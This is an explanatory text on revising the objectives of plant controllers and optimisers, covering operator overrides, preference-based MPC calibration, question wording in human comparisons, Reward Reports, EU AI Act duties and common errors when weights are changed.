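An operator who overrides the controller knows the plant and disagrees with a particular decision. The log records what she did, such as starting the second boiler by hand on three different days, but not why.

| Her reason | What it points to | Suitable correction |
|---|---|---|
| A lorry was due, and the doors would be open for an hour | Missing information | Give the controller the delivery times |
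| A deep cold spell would have spoiled the drying paint | An error in the objective | Penalise deep cold spells more heavily |
| She had never seen one boiler cope in January | Unfamiliarity | Show her some days on which it did |

The log entry is the same in all three cases. If the engineer blames the objective each time and raises the penalty per degree-hour, the plant will burn extra gas every day in response to a lorry that comes only on Tuesdays.

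When an engineer overrides the controller, it helps to ask her for a one-sentence reason at the time. Afterwards, she can enter the true conditions, including the open doors, into the simulator and score both her action and the controller's plan. If her action now scores better, the objective was consistent with her choice, and the controller lacked information or predicted badly. If it still scores worse, the formula's priorities differ from hers, or either the formula or her judgement rests on a mistake about the effects. When the disputed setting is safe, the team can try it on alternate days, with her agreement, and inspect the paint.

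An override can prevent a real improvement. In the Trane trials, the controller saved energy by running the cooling towers harder, and an operator used to the old rules might well have stopped it. But she might also have stopped it because she was worried about water use, which the reward did not include. The same override can therefore reflect unfamiliarity, a gap in the objective, or both.

An override can also help to set a weight. When the operator rejects a cheaper but colder plan, she shows the least she would pay to avoid a degree-hour of cold. This holds only if her decision and the controller's plan were based on the same facts, so the engineer should exclude the day of the lorry.

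A month without overrides may mean that the operators approve of the optimiser's decisions, that they have stopped watching, or that they avoid overrides because each one requires a form. The team can find out by asking them to judge a sample of the logged decisions they allowed.

### Calibrating a controller from comparisons

A team can ask for judgements systematically instead of waiting for overrides. Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020) do this for model predictive control in *Preference-based MPC calibration*. The person who tunes such a controller chooses its weights, its horizon and how often it acts. Programs can search for good values automatically, but they need a formula that scores each run, and people often can't write one. Zhu and colleagues instead ask only which of two runs was better.

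Their method works as follows:

1. The program picks ten settings spread across the permitted ranges and runs the controller with each.
2. The operator compares the runs and says which is better, or that they are equally good.
3. The program fits a model that gives every possible setting an estimated cost, in line with her answers.
4. It uses the model to choose the next setting to try.
5. She compares the new run with the best one so far, and the program returns to step 3.

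Let θ stand for a complete set of controller settings, and θ₁, θ₂ and so on for those already tried. The estimated cost is

Ĵ(θ) = Σₖ βₖ φ(ε d(θ, θₖ)),

where d is the squared distance between two settings. The function φ describes how the influence of each tested setting varies with distance, for instance as a bell-shaped bump, and ε controls the width. The program has to find the coefficients βₖ, which set the height of each bump.

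Her answers constrain these heights. If she preferred θ₁ to θ₂, the program requires

Ĵ(θ₁) ≤ Ĵ(θ₂) − σ + e,

where σ is a small margin and e is an allowance for error. It then looks for coefficients that keep both the allowances and the coefficients themselves small. One inconsistent answer therefore only distorts the model a little. The costs it estimates have no natural unit, and the operator never has to supply a number.

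Always testing the setting with the lowest estimated cost could trap the search near the first good run it found. The program instead minimises

a(θ) = Ĵ(θ)/ΔĴ − δ z(θ).

ΔĴ is the range of estimated costs among the tested settings. The function z is zero at settings already tried and grows with distance from them, and δ sets how strongly the program favours unexplored settings. Suppose a setting close to the best run has a scaled cost of 0.05 and a z of 0.1, while one in an untested region has a scaled cost of 0.20 and a z of 0.8. With δ at 0.3, the value Zhu and colleagues used, the totals are 0.02 and −0.04, so the program tries the setting in the untested region. With δ at zero, it would choose the one close to the best run.

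Asking an expert to compare runs has an advantage over inverse optimisation, which infers weights from past plans. Zhu and colleagues point out that learning from an expert's demonstrations can't improve on them. When she compares runs, however, the expert can prefer one she would never have thought to produce.

#### Two simulated tests

The first test used a simulated chemical reactor. The controller varied the coolant temperature to lower the concentration of a raw material from 8.56 to 2 kgmol per cubic metre. The guidelines required this within two days, with the final value no more than 3% from the target. The program tuned three settings: the time between actions, the number of steps in the horizon, and the weight on changes in coolant temperature.

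For comparison, the researchers also wrote a scoring formula, which took several rounds of trial and error, and used an automatic search to optimise the score over 50 runs. The preference method used 50 runs and 49 comparisons. The two methods produced similar behaviour with rather different settings. The chosen horizon was about 8 hours with comparisons and 6.5 hours with the formula, and the weights on coolant changes also differed. The operator's answers may therefore lead to a controller she likes without determining a unique set of weights.

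In the second test, a simulated car had to keep to its lane and overtake a slower vehicle. The program tuned five settings, again with 50 runs, and the researchers judged the result satisfactory. This test is a better argument than the first for asking people to compare, because the researchers had tried to write a scoring formula for the task and failed.

The evidence is still slight. Zhu, the paper's first author, played the operator in both tests, so the person who judged the runs knew the method and wanted it to work. Each task had only one calibration, and the driving test had no independent measure of success.

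A real plant would also need far more time. Fifty reactor runs of up to 48 hours each could take 100 days, during which the raw material and the weather would change. It makes more sense to run most of the comparisons in simulation and save the plant for the last few candidates. Zhu and colleagues advise interrupting any run that becomes unstable, but on a plant the hard constraints should stop such a run before an operator has to judge it.

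As with rankings of simulated days, the operator's comparisons can't cover anything the screen leaves out, such as machine starts.

### How the question changes the answer

Two operators with the same values can still give different answers if they interpret the question differently. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether researchers can influence how people interpret the question in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised April 2026). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, here means fitting a reward to people's comparisons.

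Participants learned a grid game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gets 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the experiment separated what people valued from how they turned those values into preferences.

A route can be judged by the total points collected along it, which is how most fitting programs assume people judge, or by how good the driver's decisions were. In a short clip, a vehicle that collects a coin while moving away from its destination may end with more points than one that heads straight there, even though heading straight there was the better decision.

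The researchers tried to push people towards one way of judging or the other. In the table, "yes" means a statistically significant shift compared with a control group.

| Change to the procedure | People per group | Shift towards points collected | Shift towards quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant figures | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to use them | 10 | Yes | Yes |
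| Train in one game, test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes, but small | Not significant |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted answers slightly towards counting points. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no significant difference, perhaps because people already tended to judge that way.

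In another version of the game, vehicles could enter tunnels that led to random places. The researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping to make them consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points. Instead, the wording produced a significant shift towards judging decisions. So even researchers who study these effects can't reliably predict how a new question will affect people's answers.

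The fitted rewards usually improved when people judged in the way the program assumed. But in one experiment, training people to count points led to worse rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a difficulty in learning a reward from that kind of answer. The groups were small and the tasks were grid games, so the effects probably won't be the same size in a plant.

An operator's judgement of which day was better can depend on how the question is worded. Suppose the heating controller leaves the tank empty before a forecast cold night, but the night turns out mild and the gamble saves money. An operator may pick this day if asked which had the better results, but pick a day that ended with a full tank if asked which was better run. The calibration method of Zhu and colleagues doesn't assume that she adds up rewards, but it will still favour different settings depending on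 which question she thinks she is answering. The team should use one wording throughout and say whether heat left in the tank counts. Anyone who reuses the answers later will also need to know the wording.

### Keeping a record of changes

An objective that has changed a dozen times is hard to understand without a history. The Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues proposed for outside auditors also serve this purpose. The later paper sets out six parts:

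- **System details:** who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact
- **Optimisation intent:** the goal, the measures in the reward, the oversight metrics and known failures
- **Institutional interface:** who has an interest in the system, what explanations it offers, and how people can contest its decisions
- **Implementation:** how the team measures and scales each term, the planning horizon and the learning method
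- **Evaluation:** the tests before deployment, and how far they predict real performance
- **Maintenance:** when the next review is due, which events should bring it forward, and a log of changes

Gilbert and colleagues regard the log as the main difference from other machine learning documentation, which usually describes a system at one moment. An oversight metric crossing a threshold might trigger an early review, as might a request from a group with the right to demand an audit.

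In an entry for the heating plant, the team might record that it raised the price of a degree-hour from 5 to 6 euros on 3 March, after nine complaints in February. It would add that the day-shift manager asked for the change and that nobody had consulted the night shift. It would also predict the effects on gas use and complaints, and set a date in June to check the predictions. Writing down the prediction matters most, because people can explain almost any result afterwards.

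The proposers have written four example reports, on Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic-control project Flow. BlenderBot 3's designers helped with its report. The examples show that people can fill in the form, but not that a company would keep a report up to date for its own plant.

In *Deep RL Course*, Lambert invites outside contributors to build further reports on a public record, because he thinks the burden of documenting private companies' systems falls on the public. Outsiders can describe how a chatbot behaves, but they can't see why a plant engineer raised a weight in the objective. According to the project's website, Reward Reports, many questions remain about how the framework applies to different uses.

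Gilbert and colleagues expect the format to be most useful for systems that learn from data, and note that school bus scheduling, for example, often doesn't involve such learning. Boston's timetable suggests that the format could also help with ordinary scheduling. The form includes a question about how people can contest a decision, and the district would have done well to answer it before publishing 105 new start times.

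### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires part of such a record for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Annex IV, the developer's technical file must state what the system "is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its parameters. It must also explain the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's technical requirements. The list on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page begins with the system's intended purpose and how its current version relates to earlier ones.

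In principle, these requirements would reveal an unexplained weight. But the file is for the authorities, and a plant's neighbours have no general right to read it.

Few plant optimisers are likely to need one. Industrial systems can become high-risk in three main ways.

The first concerns critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts six listed uses, all for safety components, in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to another law firm, Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's draft guidelines include only systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and exclude functions that merely optimise it. The Commission says it may update the guidelines' examples later.

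AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, narrowed this category. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, explains that AI used solely for performance optimisation, automation or quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that saves energy in an office's cooling plant would probably fall outside this category, but one whose failure could overheat a boiler might not.

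Machinery now follows a separate route, under which the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports (see *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*).

The remaining category, employment, could affect production schedules. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists task allocation and employee monitoring among the high-risk uses. The category probably covers a scheduler that assigns shifts according to workers' past performance, but not one that only sequences jobs on machines.

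The amendment also moved the dates.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Amended date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including infrastructure and employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, under the machinery rules | – | By 2 August 2028 |

Legislators postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline reports that only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

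After selling a high-risk system, the provider must keep collecting and analysing data on its performance. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These are events such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a lasting disruption of infrastructure, so a night shift left in the cold wouldn't qualify. The organisation using the system must monitor it too, and tell the provider about problems. According to Mondaq, providers no longer have to follow a Commission template for their monitoring plans. An engineer can therefore choose whether to include complaints and overrides.

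The EU AI Act's transitional rules may discourage companies from correcting an objective. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act generally covers high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether new weights alone would count, so a cautious company might keep a poor objective rather than risk bringing the system under the Act.

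### How revisions go wrong

Changing a weight also changes the measure people usually use to judge the result. For example, the heating plant's team might lower the price of a degree-hour from 5 to 3 euros and compare two months with similar weather.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Energy cost (euros) | 2,400 | 2,280 |
| Shortfall (degree-hours) | 120 | 150 |
| Total at 5 euros a degree-hour | 3,000 | 3,030 |
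| Total at 3 euros a degree-hour | 2,760 | 2,730 |

The monthly report will show the total falling from 3,000 to 2,730 euros, an improvement of 9%. Nearly all of the reported improvement comes from the lower price assigned to cold. The plant improved by only 1% at the new price and got 1% worse at the old one. The team can avoid this distortion by scoring both months under both formulas, which requires keeping the original measurements.

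Independent measures can also become unreliable when a team tunes against them. Suppose a team tries ten sets of weights for a month each and keeps the one with the fewest complaints. If the weights make no difference and complaints average four a month, the chance that at least one of the ten months has no more than one complaint is 62%. The team would then keep weights that look excellent but should still average four complaints a month. A new trial of the chosen weights, with no further changes, gives a fairer estimate.

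Revisions can also come to favour the people who can complain most easily. If the office staff ring the facility manager whenever they feel cold and the night shift has nobody to ring, each correction will make the office a little warmer. Each change may be reasonable, but together they may be unfair. Counting complaints by shift and location helps, but a group that never complains may be content or may have given up complaining, so the team also has to visit the night shift or read the temperatures at its end of the building.

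Some harms develop too slowly for any trial to detect. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* points out that a system's time horizon can leave harms outside its objective, and the length of a trial can hide them in the same way. Suppose the plant has eight pumps whose bearings last four years on average, and a new controller halves that lifespan. In three months, the team should expect one failure instead of 0.5. If failures occur at random, there is a 37% chance of seeing none. Even after a year, when the team should expect four failures instead of two, there is about a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer.

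Inspecting the bearings would reveal the problem before they fail. Counting machine starts is quicker still, although starts are only a proxy for wear. The team should also schedule a review for several years after the change, when the people who made it may have left. For example, a maintenance engineer who finds worn bearings in 2029 will need the log to discover that somebody halved the optimiser's penalty for each start in 2026.
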